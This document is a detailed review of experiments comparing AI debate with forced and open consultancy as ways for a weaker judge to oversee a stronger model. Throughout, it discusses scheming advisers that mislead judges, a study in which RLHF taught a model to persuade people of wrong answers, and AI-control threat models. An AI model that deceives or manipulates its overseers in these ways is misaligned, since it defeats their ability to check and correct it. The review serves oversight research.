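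One could reply that debate is meant to protect a credulous judge. Both sides ask the judge to believe them, so a general tendency to agree can't decide the verdict. Khan later defended the protocol along these lines in an online discussion. A model can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A non-expert who hears only one of them may accept it, but a judge in a debate has to compare the two.

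This is a real advantage, but an opponent may not be the only way to get it. Arnesen and colleagues trained a judge to agree less readily, and debate led forced consultancy by 9 points. They used different debaters, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 22 points, though it is close to the 10 points for human judges.

### A replication without the selection

Khan and colleagues plotted the scores for correct and incorrect advisers but did not print the numbers. Fleming's small replication, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, does print its scores. Fleming ran Khan and colleagues' published code on 40 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and N set to 1, so that each model used its first attempt. The run took about four hours and cost around $60.

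| Condition | Judge's accuracy | Gain from debate (82.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted judge | 40% | +42.5 points |
| Adviser with the wrong answer | 32.5% | +50 points |
| Adviser with the correct answer | 97.5% | −15 points |
| Forced consultancy (both combined) | 65% | +17.5 points |
| Direct answering with the source | 85% | −2.5 points |

Fleming gives the combined consultancy score as 57.5%, but the 13 and 39 correct verdicts add up to 52 out of 80, or 65%. The error would raise debate's gain over consultancy from 17.5 to 25 percentage points.

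The judge sided with the adviser in 66 of the 80 sessions, or 82.5%. An adviser's first attempt usually persuaded the judge, so best-of-16 selection can't be the only source of the judge's credulity. Arnesen and colleagues also found that GPT-4-Turbo agreed with a much smaller model 72% of the time before they trained that model to persuade.

The separate scores also explain why the judge did better with a correct adviser than with the story itself. The judge accepted 67.5% of the wrong advice too, so much of its success with correct advisers came from agreeing with advisers in general. The result is therefore weak evidence that good advice is worth more than the text.

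The ranking might have been different if the adviser had chosen its own answers. Suppose it had been right 85% of the time, as the model was when it read the story and answered alone. If the judge had accepted its advice at the same rates as before, the judge would have scored 0.85 × 0.975 + 0.15 × 0.325, or about 88%, which is higher than debate's 82.5%. Fleming did not test this, and the calculation, like the earlier estimates of this kind, probably overstates the judge's accuracy under open consultancy a little.

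With only 40 questions, chance could move the 17.5-point gain by about 15 points either way. The unassisted score of 40% is below the score expected from guessing, probably because of bad luck, so the gain over that baseline looks larger than it should.

### People and dishonest advisers

The human judges were far less credulous. They were 78% accurate in forced consultancy, so by the same formula they sided with the adviser at most 72% of the time. They still made more mistakes when the adviser was wrong, and individual judges varied much more in how well they handled wrong advice than correct advice.

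This is the opposite of what Michael and colleagues found a year earlier, when human judges did better against GPT-4 if it was defending the wrong answer. The newer advisers used a stronger model and had 16 drafts to choose from, yet the overall scores are nearly the same, 80% in the earlier study and 78% in the later one. Because an average doesn't show the direction of the mistakes, *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026) uses a score that counts verdicts of "correct" and "incorrect" separately.

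The models' persuasive skill also mattered when the judges were human. Khan and colleagues tested two advisers weaker than GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. With these advisers, the judges' accuracy depended less on whether the adviser was correct than it did with GPT-4-Turbo. Debates between the weaker models were also less helpful to the judges.

Khan and colleagues read every human-judged session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. The judge had gone along with an adviser who offered no plausible evidence in only 14%, so simple trust does not explain most of the errors. A judge who asks for contrary passages and gets none can't tell whether the adviser is hiding them or none exist.

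An opponent can supply those passages, so the 10-point gain with human judges is better evidence for debate than the 22-point gain with the AI judge. The human-judge result is also reasonably secure statistically, with a p-value of 0.001 when judges read finished transcripts and 0.048 when they could ask questions.

But opponents often failed at this job. In 67% of the mistaken debates, the debater with the correct answer chose poor quotes, often missing a passage that would have settled the question.

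### Quotes without arguments

The human studies of 2022 and 2023 had not established how much a judge without the story would learn from the quotes alone. Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They had both debaters and single advisers give only quotes, only arguments, or both.

The judge was by far the most accurate with only the quotes and least accurate with only the arguments. Adding arguments to the quotes lowered its accuracy because the side with the wrong answer could use them to explain the evidence away. Parrish and colleagues had found a smaller drop of the same kind among people who had access to the story.

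Compared with a baseline in which the judge reads only the two sides' quotes, letting the debaters argue makes the judge perform worse. The result suggests that this judge benefited from the evidence each side picked rather than from what they wrote about it. The opponent could still be useful, because the quotes came from two models competing to win. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because arguments are more natural for human readers and closer to how people use language models.

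### When nothing is hidden

Before settling on stories hidden from the judge, Khan and colleagues tried debate on questions where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. GPT-4 argued for two possible answers and also judged the debate. On nine of ten benchmarks, debate was less accurate than GPT-4 answering alone. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

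This baseline was demanding. For each benchmark, Khan and colleagues took the best score from four ways of prompting the model to answer, including showing it five worked examples and having it reason step by step. Taking the best of four scores raises the baseline somewhat by chance. But the model could already answer more than 70% of the questions in these sets without help, which left limited room for improvement.

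They also tried a weaker judge, Claude 2, with GPT-4 as the debaters. On sets such as MMLU, Claude 2 did no better judging debates than answering directly. They suspected that it wasn't good enough at weighing arguments. Switching to the harder, graduate-level science questions in GPQA didn't help either, because the debaters seemed to them to know too little to make a persuasive case.

Khan and colleagues recommend a different baseline for each kind of task. They compare debate with forced consultancy when the source is hidden from the judge, and with the judge's own best attempt when nothing is hidden. The choice of baseline therefore explains part of the contrast between debate's success on stories and its failure elsewhere. On the stories, the closest equivalent to a judge who sees everything is direct answering with the source, and debate lost to that baseline too, by 76% to 92.5%.

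## Letting the consultant choose its answer

In forced consultancy, the experimenters choose the adviser's answer because a dishonest adviser might choose badly. In March 2024, Fabien Roger argued in *Open consultancy* that this precaution is usually unnecessary and makes the baseline too easy to beat. Roger would let the adviser choose, provided it has been trained to be as convincing as possible, even if it knows more than the judge and is scheming (hiding its own aims and working against its supervisors). Because open consultancy is simpler than debate, Roger thinks debate researchers should check that their protocol beats it.

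### Training the adviser and using it

On each training question, the consultant picks one of two answers and writes a justification. The judge reads the answer and its justification, then estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. That estimate is the consultant's reward. Roger describes forced consultancy as the same procedure, except that a coin toss picks the answer.

The protocols differ more once training is over. In forced consultancy the judge still gives the verdict, but in Roger's open consultancy the adviser's choice is the final answer. Kenton and colleagues ran the first large test of open consultancy, and Elasky and colleagues used it in 2026. Both groups left the verdict with the judge and did no such training. The earlier formula, *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), applies to their versions. The score in Roger's version is *p*, the share of questions on which the adviser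 picks the correct answer, and training can change *p*.

Roger looks like OpenTrust, the protocol in which the judge believes whatever the model chooses. But OpenTrust depends on the model already being honest, whereas Roger depends on the judge's past rewards having made honesty the model's best strategy.

A study by Recchia and colleagues gives some reason to leave the judge out of the last step. They asked people hard questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants were right 55% of the time before they could chat with a model. Those who only chatted with it reached 69%, 6 points below the model's own score when asked the questions directly. Nobody had trained the model to persuade, so the study tests only the last step of Roger's protocol.

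Roger points out that ordinary RLHF is close to open consultancy, since the model chooses what to say and gets more reward when its answer is convincing. But the reward in RLHF also depends on other qualities, and the reward model has been trained on correct answers to similar questions, which wouldn't be available for questions that people can't answer. On this account, open consultancy imitates the usual case of RLHF, and forced consultancy imitates the worst case.

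### When the correct answer is easier to defend

For a given question, let *c*<sub>c</sub> be the probability the judge gives to the correct answer after reading the adviser's best case for it, and let *c*<sub>i</sub> be the corresponding probability for the incorrect answer. An adviser trying to maximize its reward defends whichever answer has the higher probability, so open consultancy gets the question right if *c*<sub>c</sub> is greater than *c*<sub>i</sub>. A scheming adviser could still pick the wrong answer, but it would lose reward each time, and training would gradually remove this behavior.

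According to Roger, forced consultancy does better than chance only if the same condition holds and the judge is well calibrated. The judge hears only one case, so it has to know how convincing a correct answer normally sounds. The table uses invented numbers and assumes the judge accepts any answer it rates above 50%.

| *c*<sub>c</sub> | *c*<sub>i</sub> | Forced consultancy | Open consultancy |
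|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 50% | 0% to 100%, as the adviser prefers |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 50% | 0% |

The second row resembles the credulous AI judge that Khan and colleagues used, which accepted about 94% of correct advice and 86% of wrong advice. If those rates held for every question, an adviser trained to persuade this judge would always choose the correct answer, even though the judge scored only 54% in forced consultancy.

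But those rates are averages over many questions, and the consultant chooses its answer separately for each one. Suppose that on three quarters of the questions the acceptance rates are 99% for the correct answer and 82% for the wrong one, and on the rest they are 79% and 98%. The averages are still 94% and 86%, but open consultancy now scores 75%, just under debate's 76%. Other mixtures with the same averages could lower its score to about 8%. The average acceptance rates alone can't show whether Roger's protocol would have beaten debate.

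Letting the adviser choose is dangerous in the cases shown in the last two rows of the table. When the arguments for both answers are equally convincing, a scheming adviser can give the wrong one without losing any reward. When the wrong answer is more convincing, the reward pushes advisers towards it, even those with no wish to deceive. Roger replies that forced consultancy is no better than a coin toss on such questions, so anyone who recognised one should toss a coin instead of asking a model. This is correct, but it helps only people who can recognise these questions. Roger first wrote that open consultancy is "always" more effective than forced consultancy and later changed the word to "usually".

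Training the judge creates another difficulty, because a judge who learns that the trained adviser is nearly always right will give every answer the highest score, and the reward will no longer favor the truth. Roger's solution is to train the judge on similar questions with known answers, using arguments for randomly chosen sides. The judge should then rate every argument as if its side had been chosen at random. Roger therefore uses the even split only to train the judge, not to answer questions.

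### Three cases in which open consultancy beats debate

Roger also argues that open consultancy can beat debate, and gives three simplified examples.

In the first, the judge's impressions are noisy. The convincingness of the correct answer follows a normal distribution with mean *ε*, and that of the incorrect answer a normal distribution with mean −*ε*. Both have a standard deviation *σ* much larger than *ε*. Debate gets the question right when the correct answer happens to come out ahead, which has probability

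Φ(√2 × *ε*/*σ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *ε* is a tenth of *σ*, debate scores about 56%. An adviser who can't foresee the noise earns the most on average by always defending the correct answer, so open consultancy scores 100%.

Roger calls some of the assumptions unrealistic. The noise in the two arguments has to be independent, the adviser must be unable to predict it, and reading the arguments side by side must not change how convincing either one is. The second assumption matters most, because an adviser who could predict the noise would defend whichever answer would sound better and would score the same 56% as debate.

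The second example is a hidden-source task with a judge who reads only Spanish. A small share of the quotes, say 4%, are in Spanish, and those convince the judge completely when they support the correct answer. The other quotes leave the judge at 50–50, so debate scores 52%. The adviser doesn't know that the judge reads only Spanish. It sees only that the judge sometimes recognises the truth, apparently at random, so its safest choice is always the correct answer. Open consultancy therefore also scores 100% here, but only until the adviser spots the pattern. After that, it could choose freely on the other 96% of questions.

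The third example is a mathematical statement that only a long calculation can settle. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to do the calculation honestly, because half the time the result will favor the opponent. A consultant that can choose its answer can calculate first and then defend the result. Roger calls this variant "CoT-before" open consultancy, after "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

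In some tasks, the structure of the problem guarantees that a true claim is more likely to be accepted than a false one. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study a lone adviser, because a user typically reviews one model's answer, and count only passed checks as evidence. In one of their examples, the adviser claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has 20 requirements and the judge checks one at random, a false claim fails at least 5% of the time, while a true claim always passes if the judge makes no mistakes. By Roger's reasoning, even that small difference would lead a well-trained adviser to tell the truth. In forced consultancy, however, a judge who accepted every claim that passed would be right only slightly more than half the time.

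Roger suggests two ways of combining the protocols. In "distilled debate", a model predicts which side would win a debate, and its prediction becomes the final answer. This removes much of the judge's noise and still rewards pointing out an opponent's mistakes, but it gives people no debate to follow and loses the benefit of calculating first. The other gives the judge both a debate and an open adviser's reasoning. This is easier to follow because the judge decides, but it brings back the judge's noise.

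### Predictions and their conditions

Roger put a 70% probability on open consultancy beating both forced consultancy and debate on QuALITY, the set of questions about stories used in the earlier experiments. The prediction assumes that developers train the consultant with reinforcement learning and use no tricks to help it learn the judge's habits from less data. He expected the advantage to be largest for a consultant that has to reason in the open before it answers, with no private notes.

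Roger gave a 50% probability that the CoT-before variant would beat both rivals on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The prediction applies only to setups that use reinforcement learning and a judge who is less capable than the adviser or has fewer resources.

Roger's evidence came from Khan and colleagues, whose AI judge believed correct advisers more often than wrong ones even after selection for persuasiveness. Selection narrowed the gap in percentage points, but Roger expected it to widen the gap in log-odds, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) for an acceptance rate *q*, which he considers the natural scale for rewarding persuasion. In Fleming's replication, which used no selection, the log-odds gap was instead larger than in Khan and colleagues' headline result. Fleming's judge accepted 97.5% of the correct advice and 67.5% of the wrong advice, a difference of 2.9 in log-odds, compared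 with 0.9 for the rates of 94% and 86% implied by the headline result. This is weak evidence against Roger's expectation, because Fleming used only 40 questions and a single extra rejection of correct advice would lower 2.9 to 2.2.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing the QuALITY prediction in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a small language model to choose one of two answers to a story question and argue for it. The reward came from a model that imitated the human judges in Khan and colleagues' study in one version, and from a general model of what chatbot users prefer in another. People with access to the story then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

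Training made people accept the model's answers more often, by 6.0 points with the first reward and 9.4 with the second, but barely made the answers more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted its answer 41.0% of the time before training and 65.1% after training with the first reward. An adviser can increase its reward by choosing better answers or by making a better case for the answers it would have chosen anyway. Roger's argument depends on the adviser choosing better answers, but Wen and colleagues found that the adviser almost entirely learned to make a better case.

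Their result doesn't settle the prediction, because a small model may not know which answer is correct, judges could consult the story, and there was no debate to compare with. The ICLR Blogposts re-examination *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* also reports bugs in the experiment. Its authors consider the bugs serious enough to threaten the conclusions, but they had only partial evidence that fixing them would change the findings.

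### A defence of the even split

A co-author of the 2023 study with student debaters replied to Roger, welcoming open consultancy as a baseline but objecting to comparing it with debates in which the sides are assigned. They argued that a model trained through debate would also learn to choose its answer, defending the one it thought most likely to win against an opponent defending the next most likely. They think open consultancy should be compared with that kind of open debate, and add that debaters could also reason before choosing.

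In the reply, this author explains that the even split was a measurement tool they wouldn't use to answer questions in practice. They repeat the concern behind the 2023 design, that a judge could score well just by deferring to an adviser who is usually right.

A high starting accuracy also leaves less room for a protocol to improve the judge's accuracy. A judge at 50–50 odds lacks one bit of information about the answer, while a judge who can already rely on 90–10 odds lacks about 0.47 bits. Any protocol can then add less than half as much information, so researchers would probably need more questions to detect a difference between two protocols.

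The same author pointed out a practical problem, that judges may stop paying attention when an adviser is usually right. Supervisors could concentrate on the cases where the model is likely to be wrong, but that would move its odds of being right back towards 50–50. The author also acknowledged in the reply that consultancy might make up much of the difference once models train under each protocol.

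Roger conceded that he hadn't considered using debate as a training reward, and that debate used this way would share the benefits of open consultancy. He also accepted forced consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for researchers trying to make debate work. His objection applies to papers on how best to use an untrusted expert, where the fair comparison is with the best alternative. He didn't accept that debaters could reason first just as well. A model can generate reasoning until some of it supports the assigned side, but for a wrong answer that reasoning may be terrible.

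### Convincing alone and convincing in a debate

Roger's case rests on treating convincingness as a property of the argument. Akbir Khan, the first author of the study with GPT-4-Turbo debaters, says it also depends on the protocol and the judge. In a debate, one judge divides belief between two answers, so the probabilities add up to 1. When separate judges each hear one adviser, the probabilities don't have to add up to 1, and both can be high. Khan sees no reason to expect judges who aren't experts to give the correct answer the higher probability.

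Khan therefore rejects the assumption in Roger's first example that placing two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing each one is. He thinks debate's value comes mainly from comparing the arguments and from the debaters' replies to each other. He also says that forced consultancy is certainly better than open consultancy when the wrong answer is easier to defend, because a scheming adviser would take every opportunity to mislead. The last row of the table above is consistent with this, with 50% for forced consultancy and 0% for open.

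The results of Khan's study support the point about protocols. The AI judge accepted correct answers from a lone adviser only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but in debates it chose the correct answer 52 points more often (76% against 24%).

They don't support the stronger claim that there is no reason to expect *c*<sub>c</sub> to be higher. Judges believed correct advisers more often than incorrect ones in that study, in Fleming's replication and in both halves of the 2023 study, with human advisers and with GPT-4. These results are all averages from stories where the judge could see verified quotes. Nobody has comparable figures for questions beyond the judge's understanding, which are the ones Khan is concerned about.

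Roger agreed that open consultancy will probably do worse than debate with very capable models, partly because how arguments interact often matters. He said only experiments can show when this starts to matter. He also accepted that he might have overstated the advantage over forced consultancy, but still thought people should be able to identify the kinds of questions where they have no signal.

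This last claim is the weakest part of his case. Experimenters can compare *c*<sub>c</sub> with *c*<sub>i</sub> only where they know the answers. For other questions, they would have to assume that the judge has the same weaknesses as on the questions they can mark.

### Disagreements about facts and about threats

Experiments could resolve some of this dispute by showing how often the correct answer is the more convincing one, how much an opponent changes that, and whether training can pick up a small difference in reward. Roger later said he would most like to see an experiment that trains an adviser to be as convincing as possible, lets it choose its side, and checks whether it ends up defending answers it believes are wrong.

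The argument about the even split is different. The first reply's author wanted to measure how much a protocol adds, while Roger wanted to know which protocol to use. They can both accept every number in the earlier studies and still prefer different baselines.

Khan attributes part of his disagreement with Roger to their different fields. Researchers in AI control assume that a model may be scheming and that its supervisors can make only a limited number of careful checks. In scalable oversight, the main problem is that the judge lacks the expertise to check. Roger's Spanish-speaking judge fits the AI control setting, because it sometimes recognises the truth and the adviser can't tell when. Khan has in mind a judge who couldn't recognise the truth at all from one side's argument. He considers open consultancy the better baseline for control.

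A third threat is that the adviser may make an honest mistake and defend a wrong answer, and under Roger's rule nobody checks the final choice. Open consultancy can extract information a model has, but it isn't designed to correct the model's errors. A debate at least assigns someone to argue for the other answer.

Both protocols offer little protection against some threats. Roger lists models that could cause a catastrophe with a few actions, before training has corrected them. Models might also avoid trying good arguments during training, in which case the reward would have none to reinforce. Both protocols also fail if models become equally persuasive when arguing for right and wrong answers.

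### Scoring how much honesty pays

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, who used OpenTrust to show that accuracy doesn't require oversight, object to using forced consultancy as the benchmark and the judge's accuracy as the measure. They argue that such debate experiments don't provide a way to compare oversight protocols in general. They propose measuring how much a protocol rewards a model for telling the truth.

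Their measure is the agent score difference (ASD), where the agent is the adviser or debater. The experimenters run each question twice, once with the agent defending the correct answer and once defending the wrong one. Each time, the agent's score is based on the probability the judge gives to the answer it defended. The ASD is the score for the correct answer minus the score for the wrong one, averaged over the questions.

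Their results use the Brier rule, which penalises squared errors. With two answers, an agent whose answer receives probability *q* scores −2(1 − *q*)², so for a single question

ASD = 2(1 − *c*<sub>i</sub>)² − 2(1 − *c*<sub>c</sub>)².

The highest possible value is 2. Here is an invented question under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | *c*<sub>c</sub> | *c*<sub>i</sub> | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
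| Judge always believes the model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| One adviser | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06 |
| Debate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.80 |

A protocol in which the judge always believes the model has an ASD of 0, because an agent scores as much for lying as for telling the truth. The honest agent is more convincing alone (0.9) than in the debate (0.7), but debate still has a much higher ASD because the lying agent does so badly in it.

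On a single question, the ASD is positive exactly when *c*<sub>c</sub> is greater than *c*<sub>i</sub>, which is Roger's condition. Any positive difference satisfies it, so an ASD of 0.06 would be enough for his adviser to choose correctly. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also measure the size of the difference, which matters if training is too imprecise to respond to small differences, or if a scheming model has other reasons to lie that outweigh a small loss of reward.

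They tried the measure on 100 grade-school math problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 models as the agents. Besides debate and forced consultancy, they tested "propaganda", in which the judge hears one side's argument and can't ask questions. They ran debate and consultancy in four versions each, and the ASD for debate was between 1.37 and 1.42.

| Baseline | Its ASD | Debate's ASD minus the baseline's |
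|---|---|---|
| Unassisted judge | 1.24 | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Propaganda | 1.23 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| Forced consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 | 1.00 to 1.14 |

The choice of baseline also matters for this measure. Debate's ASD is roughly four times that of forced consultancy but only 11% to 15% above that of a judge working alone. For debate and the unassisted judge, the average probability given to the correct answer is (ASD + 2)/4, which is 81% for the unassisted judge and 84% to 86% for debate, a gain of 3 to 5 percentage points. With only 100 questions, a difference of this size is uncertain, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiments as small and demonstrative.

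Consultancy did much worse than propaganda, which is odd because the only intended difference is that the judge can ask the consultant questions. Part of the gap may come from the wording of the prompts, which also differed. The propaganda agents used the debaters' prompt, which told them that an opponent would argue for the other answer. The consultants' prompt told them that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct and that their sole goal was to convince the judge.

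Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also calculated the judge's own expected score, which ranks the four protocols in the same order as the ASD, with debate first and consultancy last. Using the ASD would matter more in a comparison with OpenTrust, where high accuracy goes with an ASD of zero.

The benefit of honesty increased with agents' scores in all four versions of debate. In consultancy, it increased in two versions and decreased in the other two. Each trend is based on only five agents.

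Even with forced consultancy, the ASD was above zero, so on average the judge found the truth more convincing than a lie from a lone adviser. This gives some support to Roger's condition, but the judge could often solve these problems without help. The ASD also rises when an agent lies badly, and these agents were instructed to argue but had no training in persuasion. Because the ASD is an average, it can be positive even if lying works better than telling the truth on some questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should measure the worst case, since a superhuman model might need only one lie to succeed.

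## One debate protocol against several baselines on nine tasks

Khan and colleagues had used different baselines for tasks with and without a hidden source. In July 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran one debate protocol on nine tasks and compared the same debates with each baseline. Debate beat forced consultancy on every task. It did worse than a judge who had the source on the hidden-source tasks, and little or no better than a judge answering directly on the other tasks.

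### The tasks and the judges

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote all the arguments in the main experiments. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Each task had 128 questions with two possible answers, and debates lasted three rounds.

Three of the tasks hid a source from the judge:

- QuALITY, with the same set of story questions that Khan and colleagues used.
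- BoolQ, with yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. Models know many of these facts already, so an unassisted judge can do more than guess.
- A version of GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, in which the hidden text is an expert's explanation of the correct answer. A judge who can read the explanation has very little left to work out.

In five text tasks, the judge could see all the material: MMLU, TruthfulQA, GPQA without the explanation, the logic puzzles in PrOntoQA, and GSM8KQA, where the judge chooses which of two short programs solves a grade-school mathematics problem. The ninth task, MMMU, has college-level questions with images. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so it was the only judge for that task.

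Kenton and colleagues wanted this range because they consider a hidden text an artificial handicap. They expect future models to surpass people in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, as well as in access to information. A program that checks quotes against a text may have no equivalent in those areas.

For the multiple-choice sets, the researchers generally paired the correct answer with a random wrong one. The earlier story experiments had used wrong answers that human readers found tempting. A random wrong answer is often easier to rule out without help, which raises the score for direct answering and leaves debate less room to improve on it.

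### The same debates against each baseline

Kenton and colleagues plot each protocol's accuracy as a bar without printing the number, but they state which protocol scored higher and give some of the p-values. To calculate the p-values, they randomly swapped two protocols' results on the same questions 10,000 times and counted how often the difference was as large as in the original results.

The table shows how debate did against the baselines that use no adviser:

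| Judge | Source hidden: against the unassisted judge | Source hidden: against the judge with the source | Text, nothing hidden: against direct answering | Images: against direct answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse | Worse | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Worse | Better (p = 0.037) | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | Worse | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse | Worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

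Readers would conclude that debate works on every kind of task if they saw only the comparison with forced consultancy, and that it fails with every judge if they saw only the comparison with the source. The evidence from the comparison with forced consultancy is less clear for the image questions. The main text describes forced consultancy as significantly worse than debate on these questions, but an appendix reports that the p-value was not low.

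Kenton and colleagues report that debate did not meet their standard for strong evidence, which required it to clearly beat the unassisted judge or match the judge who has the source. Debate's wins over the unassisted judge were on hidden-source tasks, where that judge does not have the text.

The one win where nothing was hidden is weak evidence. If debate and direct answering were equally good, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.037 or lower about 14% of the time. These tests used the same questions, so they weren't independent, and the 14% is only a rough guide. The image result is also uncertain because it comes from only 128 questions. With that few, a score near 70% could be off by about 8 points in either direction, so the test could easily miss a modest gain or loss.

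Kenton and colleagues give the most weight to the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, and conclude that debate has a small benefit or none when nothing is hidden from the judge. They set aside Gemini 1.5 Pro because it is the same model as the debaters, and so no less capable than they are. They set aside Gemma 7B because it is probably too weak to learn much from a debate. Excluding Gemini 1.5 Pro is easy to justify, but excluding Gemma 7B is harder to justify because oversight of far more capable models would involve a large capability gap between judge and debaters, and Gemma 7B was the judge with the largest gap. Debate did worse than direct answering with both excluded judges.

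Changing the debates made much less difference than changing the baseline. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy. It also made little difference whether the debaters wrote at the same time or took turns, or whether the judge saw six worked examples first. Letting the judge reason in writing before its verdict either made no difference or lowered its accuracy.

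### How hard the forced consultancy baseline was

Kenton and colleagues consider forced consultancy a weak baseline, and some details of their setup may have made it weaker still.

Michael et al. and Khan et al. had both doubled a lone adviser's length limit. In this study, every adviser and debater had a limit of 150 words per turn, so over three rounds a judge read up to 900 words in a debate but only up to 450 from an adviser. The extra text probably doesn't explain debate's lead, because judges did about as well with one round of debate as with three, and one round has at most 300 words, fewer than an adviser's three-round limit.

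Debaters also wrote four drafts of each argument and submitted the one that Gemini 1.5 Pro rated most persuasive. The description of the main experiments mentions this selection only for debate. The selection is unlikely to matter much either, because debate was not substantially less accurate when debaters submitted their first draft.

The difference in instructions is harder to dismiss. Advisers read that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty" and that they should consider how important it was not to concede. The debaters' instructions don't rank winning above honesty, and those for the opening round don't mention conceding. An adviser with the wrong answer may therefore have defended it more stubbornly than a debater would, which would lower the baseline. None of the follow-up tests varied this wording.

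Other features favored the baseline. The judge could question the adviser but could only read the debates. In one published session, the adviser had to defend the claim that an AI first beat a professional Go player in 1996. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, asked for the names of the program and the player. The adviser gave a vaguer claim about a program from the 1990s and still didn't name the player after a second question. The judge picked the other answer, 2016, without an opponent to point out the problem.

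Kenton and colleagues also note that developers had trained the models to be honest, which may make them worse at defending wrong answers. A model without that training might mislead judges more often and lower the forced consultancy score further. It might also make debates harder to judge, so the effect on debate's gain is unclear.

### Open consultancy and open debate from existing transcripts

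Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy, which Roger had proposed four months earlier, using only sessions they had already run for forced consultancy. Each question had two of these sessions, one for each answer. They looked up which answer Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked the question directly, with the source if there was one, and kept only the session in which the adviser had defended that answer.

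This saved a great deal of computation in a study that already needed about five million model calls. It also means that no adviser in the open consultancy results chose which answer to argue for. Each argued for an assigned answer that happened to match its own, under instructions to put winning ahead of honesty. It had no opportunity to say it was unsure, as an adviser giving its own opinion might.

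The judge's instructions also came from forced consultancy, and told the judge that the adviser was arguing for "the correct or incorrect answer". A judge who knew that the adviser had picked its own answer, and was usually right, might reasonably have trusted it more. These results show how a wary judge responds to an adviser defending its real opinion, but they don't test the trained adviser that Roger proposed.

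Kenton and colleagues built open debate in the same way, by relabelling the existing debates. The debater whose assigned answer matched Gemini 1.5 Pro's direct answer became the protagonist, and the other became the antagonist. The transcripts and verdicts stayed the same, so open debate has the same accuracy as ordinary debate, apart from rare cases where the judge gave no valid answer. The relabelling is useful because it shows how often the judge sides with the model's own answer, and whether the judge does so less often when that answer is wrong.

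Open debate in this form always assigns the second debater the answer opposite to the first debater's. Kenton and colleagues suggest a version in which both debaters choose freely and can agree with each other. In the discussion with Roger, one of them said this version would probably be a fairer match for open consultancy.

### An error in the baseline

The first published results for open consultancy were wrong for the weaker judges. Roger noticed that in these results, judges scored about the same with an open adviser as they did alone on tasks with nothing hidden. This was puzzling because a weak judge could have done better by accepting everything Gemini 1.5 Pro told it. Roger guessed that the judges' suspicion had cancelled out the value of the advice.

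The comment led the researchers to check their code, and they found that the filter had mistakenly selected sessions using the direct answers of the judge's model instead of the adviser's. A weak judge had therefore been paired with an adviser that argued for whatever answer the judge would have given anyway, even when that answer was wrong.

To see how this affects the comparison, suppose a judge is right 80% of the time alone and 82% of the time after a debate. The adviser's answers are right 84% of the time, and the judge accepts 98% of the advice, whether right or wrong.

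| Whose answers select the sessions | Share of sessions with correct advice | Open consultancy score | Gain from debate at 82% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's (the error) | 80% | 78.8% | +3.2 points |
| The adviser's (corrected) | 84% | 82.6% | −0.6 points |

The mistake makes a trusting judge look like one who gains nothing from advice, which is the pattern Roger had noticed. It can also turn a small loss for debate into a small gain, even though the debates themselves are unchanged.

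The researchers reported that correcting the filter raised the weaker judges' open consultancy scores to about the adviser's accuracy, above their scores in open debate. Debate's accuracy did not change. The judges sided with protagonists slightly more often after the correction, because the mistake had also affected which debaters were labelled protagonists. The mistake made no difference when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, since the judge and the adviser were the same model.

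The text of the revised version still described open debate and open consultancy as roughly equal in accuracy on tasks with nothing hidden. In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Kenton and colleagues limit this claim to the strongest judge and say that weaker judges scored lower with open debate than with open consultancy. Open consultancy also did better on the hidden-source tasks. In the final results, debate was therefore ahead of forced consultancy everywhere, and behind or level with open consultancy.

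### Adopting the adviser's answer

The corrected results also include a measured score for the simplest baseline, in which the judge adopts the adviser's answer without hearing any argument. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-source questions, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the image questions.

These are also Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores as a judge answering directly, because Kenton and colleagues used the model's direct answers as the adviser's choices. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, debate scored below direct answering on both kinds of text task, which means below 88% where a source was hidden and below 84% where nothing was hidden. The weaker judges were generally less accurate than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so adopting the adviser's answer would very probably have been more accurate than debate with those judges too.

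To do better than adopting every answer, a judge has to gain more by rejecting wrong answers than it loses by rejecting correct ones. Using the earlier notation, where *p* is the share of questions the adviser gets right and *h* and *d* are the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, this requires

(1 − *d*)/(1 − *h*) > *p*/(1 − *p*).

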